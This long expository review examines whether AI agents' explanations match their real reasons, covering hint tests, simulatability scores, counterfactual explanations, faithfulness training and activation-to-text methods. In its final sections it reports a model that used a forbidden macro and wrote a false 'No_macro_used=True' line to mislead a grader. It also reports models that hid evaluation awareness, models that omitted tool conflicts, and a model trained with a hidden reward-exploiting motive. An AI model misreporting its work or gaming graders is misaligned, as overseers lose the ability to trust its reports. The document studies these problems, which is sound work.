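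Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that explanations of agents need to be based on traces. I think they are right about diagnosing failures, but their comparison was not a strong test, because SHAP had only the flags to work with and the researchers didn't test both methods against known causes of failure. The methods also have different purposes, since attribution is used to estimate which inputs influenced a choice, while diagnosis from traces is used to find what went wrong along the way. If the laptop's owner wants to know why the agent chose old-exports, attribution at least addresses that question. It could in principle give the word "old" a high score, which someone couldn't get from reading the log.

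### What a log leaves out

A log can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no field in a log reveals an event that the software never recorded. A digital signature can show that nobody altered the entries, but not that the log is complete. Checking that requires a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail server's list of messages.

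Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented law-firm case, in which the firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one message in the chat window, and the mail server shows that the message was sent. But the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for it. The firm's written policy requires that approval, so this one email disproves the claim. Someone who read only the agent's log would probably have thought that everything was in order. The researchers note that even all three records together can't show what the user understood or intended when confirming the message.

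Logs can also lack the context that makes an action acceptable. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorized the recipient. But recording everything can expose private data to people who don't need it.

A log also doesn't record the agent's reasons, so even a complete one can't show whether the agent chose old-exports for its size or its name. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 27% of them, the log wasn't enough to reliably infer the cause. The share was higher when the agent had misreported its own work. The log could show that an agent had claimed success too early, but often not why.

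A developer could add the model's reasoning trace to the log, but that would only prove that the model wrote the trace. The trace would still be the agent's own account, and sceptics' doubts about such accounts would still apply.

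## Do stated reasons match the decision?

Neither the log nor the agent's own account shows whether the agent chose old-exports for its size or for the word "old" in its name. Researchers have no list of the model's real reasons to compare an explanation with, so they have to test faithfulness indirectly.

Asking a model for a reason can also change its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models can become less accurate when a prompt asks for an explanation, or even when it includes a phrase like "Please answer this question". They argue partly on this basis that existing tests don't suit self-explanations. This objection seems too strong for an agent that gives a reason in every approval prompt, because researchers can test it under the same conditions. The objection matters more if researchers ask for reasons in the laboratory and apply the results to an agent that normally gives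 none.

Most tests are of three kinds.

| Test | On the laptop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hidden influence and see whether the explanation mentions it | Put "old" in a folder's name and read the agent's reason | Influences that nobody thought to plant |
| Change the input and see whether the stated reason predicts the result | Make a different folder the largest and run the agent again | Influences that stay the same in the changed cases |
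| Look inside the model | Check whether the model's internal activity for "old" affected the choice | Most of the computation, with current tools |

Researchers also tamper with reasoning traces, for instance by inserting a sentence, to see whether the answer depends on them.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked B on new questions even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the position of the answers, just as the shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings didn't mention the position of the stockings.

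Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint:

faithfulness rate = (switches where the trace acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

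*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The calculation leaves out every question on which the hint made no difference, so the 25% figure does not mean that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases where a model switched its answer to match the hint. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier result, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

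The measured rate also depended on the scoring method. Young's main judge, a language model, produced an average of 69.7%, while a method that combined keywords with three other judges produced 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two results were 68.3% and 98.9%. At least some of the judges received only 4,000 characters of each trace, so they could have missed a late admission, since one model's typical trace was several times that long. A single rate from a hint test is therefore a poor basis for deciding how far to trust a model.

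Models acknowledged 79% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 54% of those from a professor, and 36% of those that said the model had chosen the same answer before. The agent on the laptop is more likely to get a hint like the professor's. If the owner says, "It's probably all those videos," the agent may choose the videos for that reason but give only their size as the reason.

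Young also counted keywords separately in the traces and in the final answers. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the admission, but a model that has to choose one of four letters may give only the letter, with no explanation in which a hint could appear. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses information in the trace, and the main commercial products hide the trace.

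### Clues that take some working out

A model can follow a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, suspected that harder hints would leave more evidence in the model's written reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), they first repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result, within error. They then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and paired them with maths problems that the models couldn't solve or guess.

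In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without showing its steps. The researchers found only three runs in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is looser than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace passes because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false source for the calculation. When METR counted only traces that admitted using the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

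For monitoring, the looser standard may be enough. Another model, which was given the problem and the trace but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers wrote an unusual prompt to make models use them. That prompt may also have made the models more likely to reveal that they had used them.

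These results support the idea that traces are more informative on hard problems. They are less reassuring about the choice of old-exports, because a model can respond to the word "old" without writing out any steps.

### Asking why afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the influence in the reasoning trace itself. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they started the trace with a reason for leaving Einstein out, so that the model continued as if it had written the reason itself. The reasons ranged from mild, such as pseudoscientists misusing Einstein's name, to extreme, such as hatred of all humans. Afterwards they asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?"

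| Model | Item still listed (mild / extreme) | Inserted reason admitted (mild / extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% / 26.4% | 35.3% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% / 8.1% | 70.9% / 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% / 7.8% | 14.2% / 1.0% |

Without an inserted reason, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists. The trace therefore had a large effect on the answer, which contradicts the claim that traces cannot affect answers. But the models' later explanations mostly gave other reasons, such as a wish to cover more fields of science.

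The rates for mild reasons may be too low. The researchers appear to have asked the question after every run with an inserted reason, including those in which the item was still on the list. If none of those runs produced an admission, DeepSeek-R1's rate among the relevant runs would be about 63% rather than 35%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%, so that result holds up.

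All three models were much less likely to report the extreme reason than the mild one, but in Young's experiment, traces were most likely to mention the hints that involved breaking rules. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that a trace may contain a discreditable reason that the same model leaves out when asked. If so, the answer to the laptop owner's question "Why that folder?" would be less reliable than the trace written before the deletion.

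### Job applicants and loans

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that could arise in ordinary use, where few users give their agent an answer key. They had seven models decide which job applicants to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. A language model read a sample of applications and proposed details that might matter, such as gender or fluency in Spanish. For each detail, the researchers made two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that detail, and compared the decisions.

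They flagged a detail if it passed two tests:

- Among the pairs with different decisions, significantly more went one way than the other. Random changes of mind should roughly cancel out.
- The model cited the detail as a reason in no more than 30% of those pairs. Writing that religion was "not a factor" counted as citing it.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured names associated with Black applicants, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. When an added sentence about religion changed its decision, its stated reasons included religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as too great a concern in one and an acceptable risk in the other.

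With effects of this size, the stated reasons could still be right for most applicants. But an explanation about debt would mislead an applicant whose decision depended on religion. A lender that copied that explanation into a rejection letter could unknowingly break its duty to give the real reason. Reading the letter would not reveal the problem, because the debt is real and a sensible ground for refusal. To find it, someone would have to change the religion on the application and run it again.

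### How a model added 36 and 59

The clearest mismatch between a model's explanation and its workings is still Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. The model said it had carried the one, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel processes, one estimating the size of the total and the other working out its last digit exactly. Combining a total in the nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

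Anthropic plausibly suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn mental arithmetic without such explanations. The two skills could therefore develop separately. An agent might likewise have learned how people justify deleting folders, but learned to choose which folders to delete in some other way.

When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that its internal activity included the step it had written down, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it inside the model. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer.

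The researchers can also check their findings by intervening in the model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activated a representation of Texas and answered "Austin". After the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step affected the answer.

This method comes closest to observing the process, but it captured only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it showed may have been a by-product of the tools. People needed hours to analyse even a prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent that has measured 61 folders has produced far more text than that.

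### Predicting what a model will do

The most extensive evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from a test that plants nothing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will act in similar cases. Researchers call this simulatability. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it decides whether a patient has heart disease.
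2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another model predicts what the original model will answer in the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The original model answers the new case, and the researchers check both predictions.

They score the improvement with Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

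NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, NSG is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. Without explanations, the predictor was wrong in 30% of cases, and the explanations removed about 27% of those errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means that the explanations made predictions worse. NSG divides by the initial error rate because accuracy is harder to improve when it is already high. A rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is also a gain of 8 percentage points, but it removes 80% of the errors.

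The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases covering medical diagnosis, income, bank marketing, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictor models, explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

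Part of the shortfall from 100% arises because the model sometimes answers the same question differently, which makes it impossible to predict perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would score only 77.8%. Its explanations scored 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation could help because it gives sensible reasons for the answer, regardless of its source. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model that came from a different family but had given the same answer.

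| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every model family. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, the supposed ability of a model to report facts about its own workings that an outside observer would miss. Access to the reasoning trace might explain some of the advantage, but the Gemma models also showed the advantage, and they don't write a trace.

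The advantage is small, though, since the other model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the predictive value seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give, which fits the finding in *Strangers to Themselves*. A model's explanations convey little of what it may know about its own quirks.

### When every prediction is wrong

Average scores can hide bad failures. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened with about 15% of explanations from the smallest model and about 6% to 9% from the leading models. If some predictors would have been wrong anyway, these figures overstate the explanations' harm.

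In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures" because the numbers were equal. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under that principle, the car should still have continued straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the four men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

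The principle is respectable and fits the first decision, so readers could not have found the problem from the explanation alone. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of any dataset, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. In the income questions, changes to a person's education or occupation were associated with more misleading explanations, while changes to race or sex made no clear difference. The explanations therefore did not generally look like attempts to hide prejudice.

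### Does the missing fact matter?

NSG covers an explanation as a whole, whereas Rastogi (2026) tested one stated reason at a time in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The candidates are films and people offered as possible answers to quiz questions.

In one example, Rastogi asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a false sentence with a date of death to that profile and asked again. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, the model kept its original choice.

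So the stated reason did affect the choice when the model was asked again, but it was a bad reason, because *The Hole in the Wall* wasn't one of the two films in the question.

Across three small models with four options per question, the missing fact changed the choice in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence didn't, and the reverse happened in 7, an odds ratio of 3.57. The pattern was weaker with three other models (10 cases against 6). With six options (32 against 15), it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

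The clearest result, which did not concern the stated reason, came from the six-option version. Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to an option the model had not chosen. The model was more likely to switch to that option if it had named it as the rejected rival than if it hadn't mentioned it, by 36 cases to 9. The rejected rival may often be the model's second choice, which almost any change could move into first place. Rastogi concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

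About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Software could catch such errors without any information about the model's reasons. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, a bug in Rastogi's software recorded the option the model had just rejected as the model's choice. Left uncorrected, the bug would have led the study to report six significant results instead of four.

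### Asking the model what would change its mind

The laptop's agent could give a more testable explanation: "I wouldn't have suggested old-exports if you had opened it last week." This is a counterfactual self-explanation, in which the model names a change that would alter its own decision. To test it, a researcher could change the last-opened date on a copy of the disk and run the agent again.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tried this with text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Ten models, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, decided whether a film review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own answer, and judged the edited version. The main score was the flip rate, the share of edits that reversed the answer.

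Larger models did much better, with the flip rate rising by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Models usually did best when asked for the edit in the same conversation as the original answer.

Models that had to identify the key evidence before making the edit made smaller edits, which were closer to the words that people had marked as important but less likely to reverse the answer. The extra step made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. A designer who chose between the two prompts by asking people which explanations looked better would probably pick the one that produced less faithful explanations.

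High flip rates are weak evidence of self-knowledge. If a model changes "wonderful" to "dreadful" throughout a review, almost any competent model will reverse its verdict. The larger models may simply understand reviews better. Having a different model write the edits, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations, would help separate self-knowledge from skill at understanding reviews. A successful edit also needn't reveal the reason for the original decision. The laptop's agent might correctly report that it would have spared a folder called "tax-documents" without telling the owner that it picked this one for the word "old".

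### How an explanation can help and still omit the reason

A numerical example helps reconcile the positive and negative results. Suppose a researcher changes the laptop's disk in 100 different ways, and someone predicts whether the agent will choose old-exports each time. The predictions are right 70 times without an explanation and 78 times with the explanation "I chose it because it's the largest folder", since the agent does tend to choose large folders. NSG is about 0.27, well within the range that Mayne and colleagues found.

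If the word "old" decided the choice in the other 22 cases, a test that planted that word would give the explanation a score of zero, because the explanation never mentions the name. That score and the NSG score would both be correct. NSG credits the explanation for the factors it gets right across many cases, while the hint tests select the cases in which a particular factor changed the answer and check only whether the explanation mentions that factor.

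Zaman and Srivastava think that hint tests are too strict. In their study of three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed a hint test. They then applied other tests to the failed traces, such as replacing the whole trace with "..." to see whether the answer changed. In some settings, more than half of the failed traces passed another test.

They also found that a hint can influence the answer through a trace that never mentions the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to answer B. The trace would contribute to the answer, but a reader would not learn where the arguments came from.

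Their other argument, that single traces are often incomplete rather than unfaithful, is less convincing. They generated many traces for each question and measured the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With a professor's hint and 16 attempts, this chance was close to 90% for one model. But even if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would include at least one mention about 89% of the time, and the laptop's owner reads only one explanation. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

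Sun (2026) argues in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure of explanations suits every use. In the laptop example, NSG would help estimate how well the owner could anticipate the agent's usual choices, while a test with planted words would be better for finding an unusual factor that might cause the owner to lose their family photos.

### From answers to actions

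Most of these tests concern a single answer to a question. An agent takes many steps, and a mistaken reason at one step can affect all the later ones. Chaduvula and colleagues note that researchers rarely build counterfactual checks into an agent's full workflow.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied actions in a simulated poker game and separated two easily confused questions. One is whether the agent does what it says it will do. The agents nearly always did. Their stated decision differed from their action in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

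An earlier method gave mismatch rates of 22% to 26% for the first two models. The software inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, so a sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" could cause an error. The rates fell sharply once the agents had to state their decision on a separate line.

Wang also asks whether the decision follows from the agent's own reasoning. In one hand, Claude estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed 16.7% to justify staying in. It restated its rule to raise if its estimated chance exceeded the required chance by more than 5 points, but then only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Among 1,928 decisions, Wang found 218 in which Claude broke its own correctly stated rule after estimating the odds reasonably well. All but one were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from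 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

If the poker results carry over to file management, an approval prompt that says "Delete old-exports" is probably a good guide to what the agent will do next. The reason printed underneath deserves less confidence. Claude did not always act on the rule it stated, and a user who relied on that rule would have expected bolder play.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) offers evidence that written reasons can influence an agent's actions. In 400 choices between two actions in a simulated household, the researchers inserted a plausible but incorrect argument for the wrong action. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% for a version trained to evaluate actions. Without written reasons, the trained version's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75%, so its reasons helped somewhat, but it could still usually choose correctly.

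*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a way to test the reasons an agent gives partway through a task. The researcher replaces one step in the reasoning with a contradictory one, reruns the agent from that point, and compares the results. For example, working on a copy of the laptop's disk, the researcher could change "nobody has opened old-exports this year" to "someone opened old-exports yesterday". If the agent still proposes deleting the folder, its decision probably didn't depend on when the folder was last opened. As with renaming the folder, one rerun isn't enough to be sure.

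## Can a model be made to report its own workings more accurately?

Suppose the laptop's agent writes that it chose the folder old-exports for its size, when it really chose it because the name contains "old". Its developer could try to fix this by training the agent to give the real reason, or by leaving the agent's explanations alone and translating the numbers inside the network into text. Researchers have made progress with both approaches, mostly on small models or in a company's own safety tests.

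### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) began with three kinds of questions about a model's workings, all with checkable answers.

| Question | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does an internal pattern respond to? | A pattern that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" stands for city names | An existing catalogue of labels |
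| What happens if part of the internal activity changes? | Put the activity for "Rome" into "Paris is the capital of" and see whether the answer is still France | Making the swap and running the model |
| What happens if part of the input is missing? | Delete "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question | Running the model without the hint |

For the second and third kinds, the researchers intervened on the model and recorded what it did. The catalogue labels are less reliable. On one measure, the trained models' descriptions predicted the patterns slightly better than the labels did.

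The researchers trained copies of several models on such questions and tested them on new ones. For the hint task, they chose questions where the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer about half the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change 8.6% of the time. After training, it correctly predicted whether its answer would change, and to what, 83.4% of the time. A Llama model with the same training predicted Qwen's outcome correctly 58.1% of the time. For swaps of internal activity, the figures were 64.0% and 54.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, which training can bring out.

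On the laptop, the equivalent of the hint question is "Would you still have chosen this folder if it were called exports?" A developer could rename folders on many test disks, record what the agent chose, and train a copy of the agent on the results. The owner could then get a quick answer instead of rerunning the agent several times. Li and colleagues also point out that non-experts could read such answers in the conversation, without a special tool.

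However, the owner would have to think of asking about the name, because the trained model only answers the questions it is given. The experiments also train a copy of the model to explain the original, which stays unchanged. A product would need to run both models, or its developer would need to check that training hadn't changed how the agent chooses folders.

### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

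*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that tries to make models volunteer the reason for an answer. The method inserts text into a question and checks whether the model's answer changes. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead answer that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

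The reward depends on two yes-or-no facts: whether the insertion changed the answer (influence, I) and whether the explanation mentions it (mention, M).

reward = 1 if I = M, and 0 otherwise

A model therefore loses marks if it hides a factor that mattered or cites one that didn't. The second penalty is important for an interface because, without it, an agent could earn full marks by listing everything it knew about every folder, including the word "old".

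The researchers scored the results by calculating the correlation between I and M across a set of questions, half of which had an insertion that changed the original model's answer. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a score of 0.66 means it is right in about 83% of cases.

| Insertion | Model | Before training | After training | After training, unfamiliar datasets |
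|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Someone's opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| A random word | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| A random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The gains for opinions are large, and for Qwen they carried over to new kinds of questions, but the gains for random words mostly did not carry over. Training a model to disclose one kind of influence also did little to make it disclose the other. The best such result was Llama's 0.18, which the paper's text describes as a model trained on random words and tested on opinions, though its table shows the reverse. Either way, an agent that had learned to disclose "you said it was probably the videos" might still not mention the word "old".

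The scoring is also generous, because it counts any appearance of a word in an explanation as a mention. In one example, the researchers added the word "tutorially" to an answer option about giving directions, and Llama changed its answer. After training, Llama explained that the person would carry on without worrying about directions "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the reward, but a reader would not learn from it that the word had changed the answer.

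Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether training made the models worse at answering the questions. The reward applies only to explanations, but the same network produces the answers, so they could change too. The researchers took the labels for influence from the original model and never updated them, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards those labels. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. A shorter approval prompt may suit the laptop's owner, but not if it omits that a deletion is permanent.

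A model can learn to detect an influence on its answer without learning to tell the user about it. The researchers also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got much better at this, but their explanations still didn't mention the insertion.

### Is this introspection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives a simpler account of why a model explains itself better than other models can explain it. A copy of the model can use the original's internal activity directly, while a different model first has to learn to translate it. On this account, the advantage comes from the shared architecture and doesn't show that a model can inspect itself.

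Some of Li and colleagues' own results fit this well. They had several models describe the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model giving the descriptions | Score for single patterns | Score for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after practice at translating the activity | 74.1 | 33.8 |

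The earlier version did as well as the model itself, and the large model improved a great deal after it was trained on the translation. If this is self-knowledge, closely related models have it too.

The hint task is harder to explain this way, because the explaining model apparently receives only text and has no activity to translate. But Qwen could succeed at the task by working out how it would answer without the hint. Singh and colleagues accept that such self-simulation gives a model an advantage over outsiders, but they don't count it as introspection in the strong sense, which would require a model to represent its own internal states as such.

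Most of this dispute doesn't matter to a user who just wants accurate text. If the agent correctly predicts that it would have spared a folder called "exports", the user learns the same thing whether the agent inspected or simulated itself. The shared-architecture account also has a practical advantage, since it suggests that a developer could use a closely related model to write the explanations.

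The distinction between a general ability to inspect its own states and a skill learned for one kind of hint matters more when an agent meets a situation unlike those in its training, because the narrow skill might not carry over as the general ability might. The weak transfer in Cheah and colleagues' results looks more like the narrow skill. The word "introspection" could also lead users to trust an explanation on untested subjects.

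Singh and colleagues mainly tested models without special training. In earlier work, Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had planted a concept in their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they planted nothing and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these concepts as planted thoughts, and they could not reliably tell the two cases apart even when the question offered both as options. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. An agent might likewise detect that something influenced its action but misidentify the influence.

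The same paper describes a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for instance between two condos. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the models saw many choices but never the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute counted, the answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove the models' choices. Training on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. For preferences that the researchers had not given the models, it raised them from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

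The laptop's owner wants similar information about how much the folder's size, age and name each counted. But the researchers supplied the list of attributes, and on the laptop someone would have to include the folder's name in that list.

Some of a model's processing may be hard to learn about by asking the model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report when asked what it is thinking about. Claude is less able to report its other internal patterns. If the effect of the word "old" is among these less reportable patterns, asking the agent may not reveal it, and someone would have to look inside the network.

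### Turning activations into text

While a language model reads or writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate these into English. Nobody knows the correct translation of an activation, so they use a round trip:

1. Take one activation, h, from one layer of the model at one point in a text.
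2. Give it to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, which writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. Give only the description to a second copy, the reconstructor, which produces a new activation, ĥ.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ, and train both copies to make it smaller.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

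A system that always produced the mean activation, regardless of the description, would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The trained systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can do well on this score without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point in the text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. So its output reads like a report of thoughts partly because it was first trained on text written to read that way.

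There is evidence, though, that the descriptions capture something real about the model's internal activity. When Claude Opus 4.6 began a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, a description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

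Two other cases resemble the false reports that agents give their users. In one, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out, and a separate method supported this. In the other, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a type of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line stating `No_macro_used=True`. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model had not mentioned in its output.

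### Suspicions that Claude did not voice

The best-known findings concern whether Claude knows when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed signs of this awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although Claude never said it suspected a test.

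These percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. The researchers took 50 random points from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one point showed awareness. With 100 points, the figures would probably be higher. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is useful only for comparisons and can't show how strongly the model believes anything. Real coding sessions may be a fairer comparison for SWE-bench than ordinary chat. The rate there was 4%, or 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing tests.

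*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* questions whether the measure shows belief. The model's activity could instead reflect a benchmark's format or an artificial-sounding prompt, which would produce the same differences in the percentages. This objection is weaker for SWE-bench, where some descriptions named the benchmark, but recognizing a familiar format is still different from thinking "this is a test".

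The researchers also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers. This hidden motive led to odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI investigator had to find the motive. Without access to the training data, it usually failed, but it succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

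### Invented details, and a high price

The descriptions often contain false statements. In the carrot example, one quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details. A description of a text about Korean history might be right about the dynasty but name a source that the text doesn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby points were also more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows how often claims about the model's thinking are false.

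This pattern is awkward for a user interface because the method is weakest on details. The laptop's owner might be able to trust a report that the agent's reasoning involved outdated files, but a report of whether it involved the folder's name or its last-opened date would be less reliable.

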